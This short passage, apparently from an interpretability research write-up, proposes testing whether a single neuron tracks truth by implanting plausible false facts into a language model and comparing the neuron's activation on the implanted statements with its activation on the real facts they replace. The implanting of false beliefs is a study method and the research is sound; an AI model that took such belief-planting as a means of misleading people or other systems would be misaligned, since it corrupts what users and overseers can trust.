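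The same method could test a single neuron that seems to respond to truth. A researcher would implant several plausible false facts and a matching set of true ones, then record the neuron's activation on the implanted statements and on the real facts they replace. If the activation follows what the model was trained on, the neuron responds to agreement with what the model has learned. If it still follows the real facts, the researcher would first have to check whether the model has kept a competing memory of them.
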